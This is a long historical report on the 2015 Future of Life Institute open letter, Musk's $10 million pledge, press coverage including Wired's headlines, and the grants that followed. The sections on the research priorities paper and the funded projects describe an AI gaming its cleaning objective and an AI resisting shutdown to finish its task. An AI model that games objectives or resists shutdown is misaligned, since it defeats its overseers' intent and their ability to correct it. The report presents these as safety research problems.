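# Wired's coverage of the 2015 open letter on AI research and Elon Musk's $10 million gift

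## The Puerto Rico conference and the open letter

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit then less than a year old, held a closed conference on artificial intelligence in Puerto Rico and published an open letter asking for more research on keeping AI beneficial. The entrepreneur Elon Musk pledged $10 million to FLI to fund that research. Wired, the American technology magazine, ran at least two articles on these events, and newspapers and websites in several countries also covered them. Such research is now called AI safety research, and it aims to make AI systems do what people want and avoid causing harm. The coverage bears on the historical question of whether worry about AI had by then become mainstream, meaning that established AI researchers and institutions shared it, and not only philosophers or people famous for something else. The answer depends partly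 on what the news stories chose to stress and partly on what the researchers had signed.

### FLI and the warnings of 2014

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded FLI with the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre, the statistician Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark, a researcher in developmental psychology. They were concerned about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. AI was at first one of several subjects. *FLI launch event @ MIT* (Tegmark, 2014) describes the public launch on 24 May 2014, where the actor Alan Alda moderated a panel on synthetic biology, personal genetics, automation and autonomous weapons.

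That same month, Tegmark wrote an op-ed in The Independent, *Stephen Hawking*, with Stephen Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Frank Wilczek. They wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and "might also be the last". In the long term, they worried about an intelligence explosion, a hypothetical rapid rise in AI ability driven by AI systems improving themselves. They complained that hardly anyone outside nonprofit institutes studied such questions seriously, and named four of these institutes, including FLI.

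Musk's warnings began to draw headlines that summer. On 3 August, he recommended the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", as Pasick (2014) reported in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*. The book's title refers to an AI far more capable than humans at almost all intellectual tasks. On 24 October, Musk answered an audience question at an MIT aerospace event by saying that "If I were to guess", the biggest existential threat was "probably" AI. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) included these qualifiers in its text but not in its headline. Kedmey (2014), *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, took its title from a more vivid phrase Musk used at the same event.

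Hawking followed on 2 December. Asked about the new software that helped him communicate, he said that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* also quoted Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who expected people to remain in charge of the technology "for a decently long time".

By January 2015, reporters had alarming quotations from two famous people, neither of them an AI researcher. Both sat on the scientific advisory board of FLI, which organised the conference, and advised the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, which supported it.

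### Three days in San Juan

The conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", ran from 2 to 5 January. The programme in Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists a scientific organising committee of eleven, nine of whom worked in AI. The nine included the three founders of DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought a year before; Peter Norvig, Google's director of research; Russell, Norvig's co-author on the field's standard textbook; and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell, who had together chaired an earlier panel on AI's long-term future for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading society of AI researchers. The other two members were Tegmark and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson. Tallinn, FLI and CSER funded and organised the conference. *The Future of AI* (2015), FLI's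 collection of participants' biographies, also lists law professors, philosophers, a hedge fund partner, and Google staff from research, public policy and executive communications.

After a morning of overview talks on Saturday, the programme gave about three hours to each of four themes. The economists went first and discussed how to gain from AI without wrecking the labour market. On Sunday morning Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Dileep George of the start-up Vicarious and Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon spoke on whether and when anyone would create human-level AI. The organisers asked them to leave what would happen afterwards to the late-afternoon session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", where Musk, Bostrom, Selman and Tallinn spoke. The panellists were Shane Legg of DeepMind, the AI professor Murray Shanahan, the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, and Eliezer Yudkowsky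 of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had worked on the dangers of superintelligence for years. Monday morning covered law and ethics, including liability. The organisers gave the example that if self-driving cars halved the 32,000 annual road deaths in the United States, the manufacturers would still face 16,000 lawsuits.

Superintelligence was therefore on the agenda, listed with a question mark in one of four themed sessions. The participants' conclusions are harder to establish. In *Let's Get Prepared!*, Tegmark (2015) reported that most of the AI researchers present put the odds of machines matching people on all cognitive tasks "during our lifetime" above 50%. He was an organiser summarising the views of a group the organisers had picked, and he gave no tally. The following month, CSER's director, Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had also attended, told the public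 in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that most experts and surveys placed human-level AI at least decades away. The two statements are compatible, since a lifetime is several decades, but the second makes human-level AI sound much more distant.

No journalist could check either one against the discussion itself. FLI invited no media and applied what it called Chatham House Rules. The usual rule lets participants repeat what they heard if they do not identify the speaker, but FLI's version barred anyone from sharing another person's talk or statements without permission. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reported that roughly 70 people attended and that FLI had planned the meeting for at least six months without alerting reporters. In mid-January the organisers were still declining to provide a full list of attendees.

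Galef (2015), in *AI Conference*, announced on 11 January that most speakers at the conference had posted their talks. *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people had long discussed AI risk, welcomed "another extraordinary year for AI risk concerns going mainstream". FLI's programme links to slides from Bostrom, Selman and Tallinn, but to none from Musk. A reporter who had not been in Puerto Rico thus had the letter, the paper attached to it, some slides, and whatever participants chose to say in interviews.

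### The argument of the letter

The letter's text in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is four paragraphs long. It opens by describing how researchers had concentrated for about twenty years on intelligent agents, systems that perceive and act in some environment, and had understood intelligence as the ability to make good decisions, plans or inferences. Shared theory, more data and more processing power had then brought striking successes in speech recognition, image classification, machine translation and self-driving vehicles.

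The signatories then argue that once a technique leaves the laboratory and earns money, even a small improvement is worth a great deal, which attracts more investment and leads to further improvement. They infer that AI's effect on society is likely to increase. The benefits could be huge, possibly including the end of disease and poverty, so they think it important to learn how to secure them "while avoiding potential pitfalls".

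The signatories wrote that AI research had so far dealt largely with techniques that are "neutral with respect to purpose." A better learning algorithm, for example, is better whatever its owner wants from it. They called for more research on making capable systems robust and beneficial, writing that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." They said this work would need economists, lawyers and philosophers as well as computer scientists, and that there were concrete problems to start on immediately.

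The letter's four paragraphs never use the words superintelligence, extinction or existential risk, and they give no date for human-level AI or estimate of the chance of disaster. Their gravest word is "pitfalls". The restraint looks deliberate because the letter shares a passage almost word for word with the op-ed of May 2014, on what people might achieve once AI tools magnify human intelligence. That passage leads to a warning in the op-ed that AI might be the last event in human history, but to the sentence about pitfalls in the letter. An AI researcher who thought superintelligence was a fantasy could sign the letter without discomfort, but probably not the op-ed.

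### The research priorities document

The signatories pointed to a longer attached document on research priorities for examples of the research they wanted. The published version, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), incorporates suggestions from people at the conference and treats short-term and long-term problems separately.

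The short-term part begins with jobs, inequality, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy. It then divides the technical work into four areas. Verification means proving that a system meets its specification, and validity means checking that the specification itself is right. Security protects the system against tampering, and control lets people correct it once it is running.

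The difference between verification and validity is the easiest to miss, and the paper states it formally. Verifying an agent means proving a theorem of the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the agent's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". An agent with a flawless proof may still do harm, either because φ is false in the real world or because ψ was the wrong requirement. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, and can empty its own container, will score best by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. The requirement should have been a clean floor. Mathematics alone will not expose this error, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" against which to check ψ. Selman had this sort of failure in mind when he told Popular Science that it was reasonable to study how to stop systems from reaching their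 goals "by something dramatically different than you could anticipate".

The long-term part concerns systems that might learn with human-like breadth and outperform people at most cognitive tasks. Russell and colleagues concede that researchers disagree widely about the chances of building one. But they argue that few would call the probability negligible with great confidence, given that confident experts have been wrong before. In 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. They therefore consider modest spending on research justified, just as home insurance is justified even when the chance of fire is low. The comparison supports only a small research budget. It also depends on early research being helpful, whereas an insurance policy pays out on known terms.

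This part covers harder problems under the same four headings. Under control, the main example is a system that resists being switched off, which it could do without malice or a survival instinct. If a system selects whichever actions best complete its task, and being switched off would prevent it from completing that task, then avoiding shutdown becomes a natural subgoal of almost any task. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" calls a system without this tendency "corrigible" and suggests looking for utility functions, the numerical scores by which an agent ranks outcomes, that would give it no reason to resist. Acquiring resources raises a similar difficulty, since information, security and freedom of action are useful for many goals.

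"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence," the document attached to the letter, discusses superintelligence and the intelligence explosion cautiously, at the end of its section on long-term control. It quotes the AAAI panel that Horvitz and Selman had chaired in 2008–09, which recorded "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion" but recommended more research on it. It also cites a new Stanford study of AI that listed loss of control among its topics. The subject that had made headlines in 2014 was therefore one research question among dozens in an attachment, and a signature on the letter does not show what the signatory thought of it.

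### Signatories and dates

Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015) dates the announcement to Sunday, 11 January 2015. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) bears the same date, and Latin Post's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking Warn of Artificial Intelligence Dangers* (2015) reproduces a tweet from that day in which Musk linked to the letter. Bloomberg dates the release to Monday, 12 January, when several newspapers ran the story.

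By CSER's count, over 70 AI scientists and AI safety researchers had signed at that point. The list soon included much of the field's leadership. Tom Dietterich, the president of AAAI, signed, as did Francesca Rossi, who headed the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. All three DeepMind founders and Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, signed too. So did Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, whose work on neural networks contributed to many of the recent successes. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and several of their colleagues also signed. Musk is 37th on the published list and Hawking 46th.

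The number of signatures kept growing for months. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) appeared as a letter to the editor in the winter issue of AAAI's quarterly, AI Magazine, with a note that nearly 7,000 people had signed by press time. The editor wrote that many were AAAI Fellows, but the signatories also described themselves as artists, filmmakers, futurists and health-care professionals. The total is therefore weak evidence of opinion among AI researchers, and the names at the top of the list are much better evidence. The Future of Life Institute's page for the letter now shows 11,251 signatures above a line that still reads "over 8,000". The page gives its publication date as 28 October 2015, more than nine months after the letter first appeared.

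## How Wired and other outlets reported the events

Wired, published in San Francisco since 1993, covers how new technology affects culture, the economy and politics. It had run grave warnings about technology before 2015, notably Bill Joy's April 2000 essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us." Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species.

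### Wired's two articles

In mid-January 2015, Wired ran "Elon Musk Donates $10M to Keep AI From Turning Evil". On 16 January it published "AI Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World's Brightest Minds", by Robert McMillan. This report's author did not consult the text of either article, so the analysis below relies on their headlines, dates and bylines, and on references to them elsewhere.

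FLI's *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* (Galef, 2015) linked to Wired twice in a short list of stories about the gift. Ten days later, its *January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015) listed Wired first among fifteen outlets that had featured the open letter. *Ai Yai Yai*, an item in the news digest NextDraft, quoted an unnamed speaker from McMillan's article, who observed that computer vision and speech recognition were starting to work and that faster development was "making it more urgent to look at this issue". The letter's signatories had also argued that recent progress made research necessary.

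McMillan's headline is much more dramatic than that passage. It attributes the worry to "the World's Brightest Minds", which could include Hawking and Musk as easily as Hassabis or Hinton, so a reader could not tell whether the worried people built AI systems or were famous for something else. The headline also says that AI has "arrived", whereas the signatories had written of steady progress and of successes in particular tasks. They called research on robust and beneficial AI "important and timely", but did not say they were really worried.

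Wired's headline about Musk's gift is easier to assess because FLI's own announcement is available for comparison. Siegel (2015) reprinted the announcement on the robotics site Robohub on 15 January under the title *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*. Wired's headline has the same first seven words but ends with "From Turning Evil" instead of "beneficial".

The two endings describe different problems. Whether a system is beneficial depends on its effects, but a system that turns evil must acquire bad motives. The examples in the research priorities document involve no such change. The robot vacuum cleaner follows its instructions exactly, and the system that resists shutdown does so only to complete its task. A reader who took "evil" literally would look for malice in the machine and miss the mistake in the instructions people gave it.

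Other people also used the word "evil". Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute who had signed the letter, subtitled his commentary on it "don't be evil and make things better", echoing Google's old motto. When FLI announced its grants later that year, the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* used the word again. Musk had also invited such language by comparing work on AI to summoning a demon. "Turning evil" was therefore a fair enough paraphrase of Musk's fears, though it poorly described the research he had agreed to fund.

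Wired's headline also left out Musk's stated reason for giving and presented him as acting alone. In the announcement that Siegel reprinted, Musk cited "all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important" and said that he agreed with them. By this account, he was following the researchers' lead.

### Other headlines about the letter and the gift

Several newspapers described the letter soberly. On 12 January, the Financial Times ran a story by Tim Bradshaw headlined "Scientists and investors warn on AI", which presented a recommendation as a warning but gave a reasonable idea of who had signed. The Guardian's headline the same day was closer to the text: "Experts including Elon Musk call for research to avoid AI 'pitfalls'". It correctly described the signatories as calling for research and quoted their word "pitfalls", but Musk was the only expert it named.

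Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks*, a story from the science and science fiction site io9, also recast the letter as a warning, though it said the signatories were not asking for a ban. George Dvorsky, an io9 contributing editor, was an early signatory.

CNET and the BBC went further. In *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, published on the technology site CNET, Statt (2015) began by saying that a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind" was still decades away, and that experts were already working to prevent the worst "when -- not if" machines became smarter than people. He described the letter as a pledge to coordinate progress so that AI would not grow beyond human control. The letter contains no such pledge, and its signatories took no position on whether machines would surpass people. Statt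 also quoted the letter's sentences about huge benefits and about systems doing what we want, however, so an attentive reader could notice that the letter's tone differed from his.

The BBC's headline, *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*, was more misleading, because the signatories had asked for "expanded research" on making AI robust and beneficial and had not proposed slowing down any other kind. The story itself was milder. It summarised the letter's account of recent progress, mentioned the hope of ending disease and poverty, and gave job losses as a short-term concern. For the long term, it described limiting the damage if an AI system in charge of infrastructure broke down. But under the subheading "Rampant AI", the BBC added the story's most frightening sentence, Hawking's remark about the end of the human race, which came from an interview he had given the previous month, before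 the conference.

Reporters covering the gift focused instead on Musk's wealth and fears, and their headlines referred to science fiction. Engadget's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI from going full Skynet* (2015) alluded to the computer network that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. The article took "beneficial" to mean that future computers would still listen to people after surpassing their intelligence. It also said that "Musk isn't some outlier", citing Hawking's fears and the "plenty of researchers" who had signed FLI's letter. This treats signing the letter as agreeing with Musk, which the letter's wording does not support.

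The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* (2015) had an equally alarming headline above a more careful article. It reported that FLI did not aim to halt AI research, and that Tegmark had avoided calling the organisation the Existential Risk Institute in order "to emphasize the positive". Its main example, taken from Bostrom, was of an instruction carried out in a way nobody intended, rather than an uprising: a superintelligence told to make people happy might implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. To show that FLI was more than "some social club for rich weirdos", the article noted that Hawking and the actor Morgan Freeman were on its advisory board. Apart from Hawking and Bostrom, it described the academics on the board only in general terms. It did not mention the AI researchers who had signed the letter, although they were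 better evidence that specialists took the subject seriously.

In most of these stories, the text was more accurate than the headline, which is common in journalism because editors often write the headlines. The difference matters here because many more people see a headline than read the article. Someone who saw only the headlines would have thought that experts feared machines and that Musk was paying to stop them.

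### Sofge's criticism in Popular Science

The journalist Erik Sofge objected to this coverage within days. In Popular Science, he described the letter as "a pretty bloodless affair" and accused reporters of presenting it as a call to protect humanity from machines and to restrain AI research. He criticized stories by CNET and the BBC and did not mention Wired. He wrote that neither story included comment from the people who had drafted the letter or the research document. The reporters had used old quotations from Musk and Hawking instead, though neither man was a specialist in AI.

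His description fits the BBC story, where every quotation comes from the letter or Hawking. FLI was partly responsible for the lack of other material because it had kept the press away from the conference, but reporters could still have phoned the signatories. Sofge himself interviewed two people involved, Selman and Krakovna.

Selman, who had contributed to both the letter and the research document, told Sofge that the popular press "goes for this really extreme angle of superintelligence". People could worry about that, Selman said, "but it's not that big of a worry for us". He saw it as a suitable problem for "a few people" to define, much as theoretical physicists might calculate the effects of a cosmic cataclysm. Selman was more interested in nearer problems. Sofge gave the example of a mortgage company whose machine learning system might violate an applicant's privacy, and possibly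 the law, by digging too far into personal data.

Selman also explained why he doubted that an AI system could rapidly make itself far more capable. Computer scientists know that something possible with unlimited resources may still be impossible in practice. Ability does not grow in proportion to computing power, because problems become more complex as the number of variables grows. This argument leaves open the possibility of slower progress to the same point. Selman accepted that much of the field expected machines to match people at certain abilities, such as speech and vision, within 10 or 20 years. He was much less sure about programming, mathematics and other creative work, where he thought the barriers might be fundamental.

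Krakovna was alarmed that reporters had concentrated almost entirely on superintelligence. She told Sofge that FLI had wanted to show that AI researchers were "a community of responsible people" trying to build beneficial systems. She still thought the subject deserved attention, but objected partly to whom the press was quoting. In May, Krakovna (2015) complained in *What AI researchers say about risks from AI* that the media "relentlessly" covered the concerns of Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates, and recommended an article about prominent AI researchers' views on extreme risk.

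Sofge was right about the two headlines, but some of his claims went beyond his evidence. He told readers that journalists were "lying", although careless or hurried reporting would also explain the stories. He described the researchers who were extremely concerned about superintelligence as an "extreme minority" without citing a survey or a count. The press was also not alone in linking the letter to the fears of famous people. Toby Walsh, an AI professor who had signed the letter, quoted the warnings of Hawking and Musk in The Conversation's *Artificial intelligence should benefit society, not create threats* and then presented the letter as a response "to such concerns".

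When Musk announced his $10 million pledge on 15 January, Sofge added an update to his Popular Science article, conceding that he had "underplayed FLI's interest in taking immediate action related to superintelligence". He also suggested that he might have underestimated how panicked Musk was. In the video announcing the gift, Musk had said, "You can construct scenarios where recovery of human civilization does not occur."

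The update does not justify the headlines about protecting mankind and reining in research, since the letter still asked for more research. But it does weaken Sofge's suggestion that reporters had introduced the idea of existential risk themselves. The BBC had accurately described FLI as an organisation trying to head off risks that could wipe out humanity. Reporters could write quite different stories depending on whether they focused on the letter's mild text or on the grave fears of the organisation behind it.

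### What the signatures meant

Two weeks later, after Gates had also expressed concern about superintelligence, Sofge wrote *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) for Popular Science. He questioned four people who worked on machine learning: LeCun, Bengio, and the Vicarious founders Dileep George and Scott Phoenix. From Phoenix's answer, Sofge concluded that Vicarious was doing nothing about superintelligence, although Musk had said he invested in the company to keep an eye on AI. LeCun said that intelligence is distinct from autonomy, so a very capable machine need not have any drive to act on its own. He called Musk's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons "exaggerated, but also misinterpreted". Bengio also played down the present danger without ruling out a future one.

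All four had signed the letter, though Sofge did not draw attention to this. Their signatures show that people could support FLI's research programme while regarding superintelligence as remote or unimportant.

Dina Bass and Jack Clark reported the same division in Bloomberg on 4 February, under the headline "Is Elon Musk Right About AI? Researchers Don't Think So". They wrote that Tegmark had circulated the letter to find common ground between people who saw superintelligence as an existential risk and people who thought one-sided coverage was harming the field's reputation. Etzioni, who belonged to the second group, signed the letter but considered runaway AI unrealistic. Bloomberg's headline also overstated the case, since Russell, himself an AI researcher, had signed both the letter and the much graver 2014 op-ed.

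Sandberg, a signatory who considered very capable future systems the most serious risk, understood the letter in the same way. In *Artificial intelligence*, Sandberg (2015) wrote that the letter "makes sense even if one doesn't worry about superintelligence or existential risk". Researchers might sign it because they feared catastrophe, because they thought catastrophe unlikely but worth a little study, or because they cared only about privacy, faulty software or liability for self-driving cars. Selman also saw a reason for sceptics to sign, telling Sofge that the letter was meant to calm public fears as well as to raise near-term problems.

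The signatures are weak evidence of how many AI researchers shared Musk's fear of catastrophe, because Tegmark had sought a text that people with and without that fear could accept. They are better evidence that leading researchers supported work on safety and were willing to put their names beside those of Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

The 2015 interviews also cannot show what proportion of AI researchers were worried about the risk. Sofge said he had chosen his four researchers for their experience and not their opinions, but four people are too few to represent a field. The blogger Scott Alexander answered him in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, the article that Krakovna recommended. Krakovna reported that Alexander listed only prestigious researchers who had made several strong statements about extreme risk or an approaching singularity, the point at which AI progress escapes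 human control. Such a list can show that some serious researchers were worried, but not how common the worry was.

The same difficulty arose eight years later with a much more alarming FLI letter, which called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. *Why They're Worried* (2023), a set of interviews with expert signatories, found a wide range of motives. A few interviewees shared the letter's existential focus, while many were much more concerned about current problems. Moshe Vardi, a Rice University computer scientist who had also signed in 2015, was in the second group and told the interviewers that "doomsday is not upon us."

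## What Musk's $10 million paid for

### The pledge and the call for proposals

Musk announced his pledge on 15 January 2015, four days after the letter appeared, citing the researchers' support for AI safety. FLI would distribute the money as grants open to researchers anywhere in the world. In its announcement that day, CSER (2015) said most of the money would go to technical AI research and the rest to related work in fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy.

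The Future of Life Institute opened the competition a week later with a call for proposals, *Grants RFP Overview* (2015). The organisers expected to spend about 50% of the money on computer science, 20% on policy, 15% on law, ethics and economics together, and 15% on education, depending on the applications they received. They offered project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000 and larger grants for founding a research centre on AI policy.

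Applicants had to work on making AI more robust or beneficial, and FLI would not pay for research that only made it more capable. It gave priority to work that would still be useful if AI came to "greatly supersede current capabilities". Researchers could also study near-term problems if their solutions were likely to be first steps towards long-term solutions. FLI particularly wanted projects that ordinary funders would consider too speculative or too far outside the mainstream.

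FLI was much blunter in this call than in the letter. Unlike the letter, the call included the op-ed's warning that AI might be the last event in human history. Hundreds of researchers still applied, though applying for money does not mean they agreed with the funder.

### How FLI chose the winners

Applicants for project grants had to send a summary of 300 to 500 words, a draft budget and a CV by 1 March. A panel screened these and invited some applicants to submit full proposals of up to 15 pages by 17 May. Outside experts reviewed the proposals confidentially, and a panel of scientists ranked them and adjusted some budgets. On 1 July, FLI announced 37 winning teams and about $7 million in awards.

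There had been nearly 300 applicants, so about one in eight succeeded. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), they had asked for $105 million in total, about fifteen times what FLI awarded. This is good evidence that many researchers were willing to work on the subject if somebody paid them, but weaker evidence that they had already been worried about it.

The winners included prominent researchers such as Dietterich, Rossi and Manuela Veloso, a former president of AAAI. FLI's press release, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015), quoted all three. Rossi said the programme filled a gap in international research funding.

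The three largest awards, however, went to people close to FLI. Bostrom, Russell and Rossi all sat on its scientific advisory board, and the grants they led came to about $2.1 million, almost a third of the total. They were obvious candidates in a very small field, and FLI had promised outside review. But these awards are not evidence that interest had spread beyond the people already involved.

Open Philanthropy, an American funder created by the foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, followed the competition closely and later contributed to it. Its staff thought the review panel was strong and made good decisions, but that the timetable was too compressed and the instructions were sometimes unclear. FLI had told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, which pushed budgets down. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped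 out between the rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that the small sums were part of the reason, though it did not get to ask the applicants.

It also suspected that these withdrawals partly explained why the winning projects included relatively little on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. The gap was awkward because neural networks had contributed to AI's recent successes. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun led none of the funded projects.

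### The projects

The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to a joint centre run by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, and CSER at Cambridge. FLI had asked prospective centres to compare possible AI policies, from industry guidelines to binding regulation, and to forecast how AI would develop under each. Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) announced that the grant would make the Future of Humanity Institute the world's largest research institute working on technical and policy responses to smarter-than-human machines.

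Three projects studied how AI systems could learn what people want by watching what they do. If designers cannot write down the right requirement, as with the robot vacuum cleaner, a system might infer it from human behaviour instead. Owain Evans at Oxford received $227,212 to work on a problem with this idea, which he described in the project summaries in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Existing algorithms for inferring preferences assumed that people always choose the best way to get what they want. Under that assumption, someone who keeps putting off a tax return must prefer to pay the late fine. Evans planned to develop algorithms that allowed for procrastination, impulsiveness and poor planning, and then compare their inferences with people's own judgements about their preferences.

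Dietterich's $200,000 project dealt with situations that a system's designers had not foreseen. A standard decision-making program lists the possible outcomes of each action, weighs how good each outcome is by its probability, and picks the action with the best average. This works for uncertainties the designers know about, such as whether a pedestrian will cross the road. It can fail badly when something happens that is not on the list. Dietterich proposed algorithms that would detect unexpected changes, rule out unsafe actions before looking for the best remaining one, and turn to people for help.

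Paul Christiano, at Berkeley, received $50,000 to study a compromise between constant human supervision, which is slow and expensive, and no supervision, which is dangerous if the AI system has the wrong goal. His proposed system would predict what a human operator would have done and act on that prediction. He identified two problems to solve: the system might predict wrongly and cause harm, and some tasks might be too complicated for the operator to judge without help.

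MIRI received $250,000 for a project led by Benja Fallenstein on aligning superintelligence with human interests. The project aimed in part to improve simple mathematical models of corrigible agents, which do not resist correction. The project summary in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* compares such models to the rocket equations Konstantin Tsiolkovsky worked out in 1903, long before anyone could build a rocket for spaceflight.

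Other grants covered problems that could arise without advanced AI. Peter Asaro of the New School received $116,974 to study who should be liable when autonomous systems cause harm, and Heather Roff of the University of Denver received $136,918 to study human control of autonomous weapons. Vardi received $69,000 for a one-day meeting in Washington on AI and the future of work. He wanted policymakers to hear an informed discussion instead of the "typically-alarmist" accounts in the mainstream media.

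Little of this work was about stopping AI from "turning evil", in the words of Wired's headline. Perhaps the closest was a $196,650 project at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA on keeping machines benevolent as they modify themselves. Only two of the 37 project titles mention superintelligence, and those two grants received about 5% of the money. The titles understate the interest in superintelligence, since the Oxford-Cambridge centre and several other projects also considered AI's long-term future. Even so, FLI spent much of the money on problems that someone could take seriously without sharing Musk's fears.

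The final split was close to the planned one. About 60% of the money went to technical research, if seven projects on law, ethics, economics and long-term strategy count as non-technical. The policy centre received 22%. Conferences and education received 7%, less than half the share FLI had expected to spend on education alone.

### The sums

Musk's donation could contribute at most $6 million to this round of grants, although the Oxford Martin School described the 37 teams as sharing $10 million. FLI had to spend the money from Musk's donation at a rate of $2 million a year for three years.

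The even split made short projects awkward. Suppose FLI had spent $600,000 of the first year's $2 million on one-year projects and the other $1.4 million on three-year projects. The three-year projects would have cost another $1.4 million in each of the next two years, leaving $600,000 a year unspent. FLI would have spent $1.2 million less than its $6 million budget while turning good applicants away.

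Open Philanthropy helped by persuading many applicants to spread short projects over a longer period and by adding $1,186,000, which could pay for shorter projects. Its representatives attended the panel's final meeting in late June and chose an amount that would cover all the proposals the panel considered strongest. Its contribution made up about a sixth of the $7,186,000 then available.

FLI gave the total it awarded as $7.1 million in its annual report and gives it as $6.5 million on its current page for the programme. The individual awards listed in the annual report add up to $6,704,830. These were the amounts FLI recommended, so later adjustments might explain some of the difference, but FLI doesn't reconcile the figures in either document.

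The listed grants averaged about $181,000, or about $145,000 without the Oxford-Cambridge centre. The median of the other grants was $125,000. Ten of the 32 research projects received less than the $100,000 that FLI had advertised as the approximate minimum, and the smallest received $20,000.

These grants were small for academic research. Open Philanthropy later noted with some surprise that many projects lasted three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, less than it would expect a graduate student to cost. A three-year project with the median grant would have had about $42,000 a year.

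### The remaining $4 million

When FLI announced the winners in July 2015, it planned to spend the other $4 million of Musk's pledge on whichever areas turned out most promising. It announced a second set of awards three years later, in July 2018. *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) reported that ten more projects would share $2 million, and confirmed that both rounds were part of Musk's original $10 million.

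Competition was stiffer this time, with 181 teams asking for a total of $47 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019). Long-term questions had been one part of the 2015 programme, but FLI had now narrowed the whole programme to them, specifically to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle as wide a range of tasks as a person can. The winners included Allan Dafoe, then at Yale, who received $276,000 for a programme on governing AI, and The Anh Han of Teesside University, who studied how to encourage competing developers to keep safety agreements.

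The two rounds account for $8 million. There appears to be no public record of what happened to the last $2 million, or of whether Musk ever paid it. The Musk Foundation gave FLI $4 million in 2021, according to a tax filing reported in *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year* (Alexander, 2022), but the report doesn't connect that payment to the 2015 pledge.

### Open Philanthropy's review

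About eighteen months after the projects began, Open Philanthropy published an assessment of the results. It was not an independent evaluator, since it had paid for part of the programme and FLI staff reviewed the assessment before publication. Many of the judgements came from Daniel Dewey, who had helped FLI run the competition and written the research priorities document with Russell and Tegmark before joining Open Philanthropy. These ties gave the reviewers reasons to be kind, so their criticisms are more persuasive than their praise.

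By FLI's count, the grants had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops, though the workshop count includes those that grant recipients only took part in. Neither count measures how useful the research was, and Open Philanthropy offered them only as a rough guide to how many researchers had encountered ideas about AI safety.

Dewey judged four projects especially likely to help the field grow. Open Philanthropy thought nine others were unlikely to have happened without the competition and promising enough that it might have funded them itself. It was less enthusiastic about six projects on policy and strategy, which it probably would not have funded directly. Another eight grants went to people or organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Open Philanthropy thought these recipients might well have done similar work anyway.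 The reviewers had not examined the projects in depth and expressed low confidence in several of these opinions.

Open Philanthropy also tried to work out what its own money had achieved. About eight of the 37 projects had been below the funding cutoff when it decided to contribute. Judging by their first-year reports, six of the eight had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Some might have received money anyway if FLI had cut other grants, so Open Philanthropy could not take credit for all eight.

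There were signs of influence outside the programme. An official at the National Science Foundation, a major US government funder of research, had contacted Russell partly because of the open letter. Russell then argued for including language similar to FLI's in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy did not know whether the grants had played any part in this. It also had the impression that press coverage had improved somewhat, but was unsure why.

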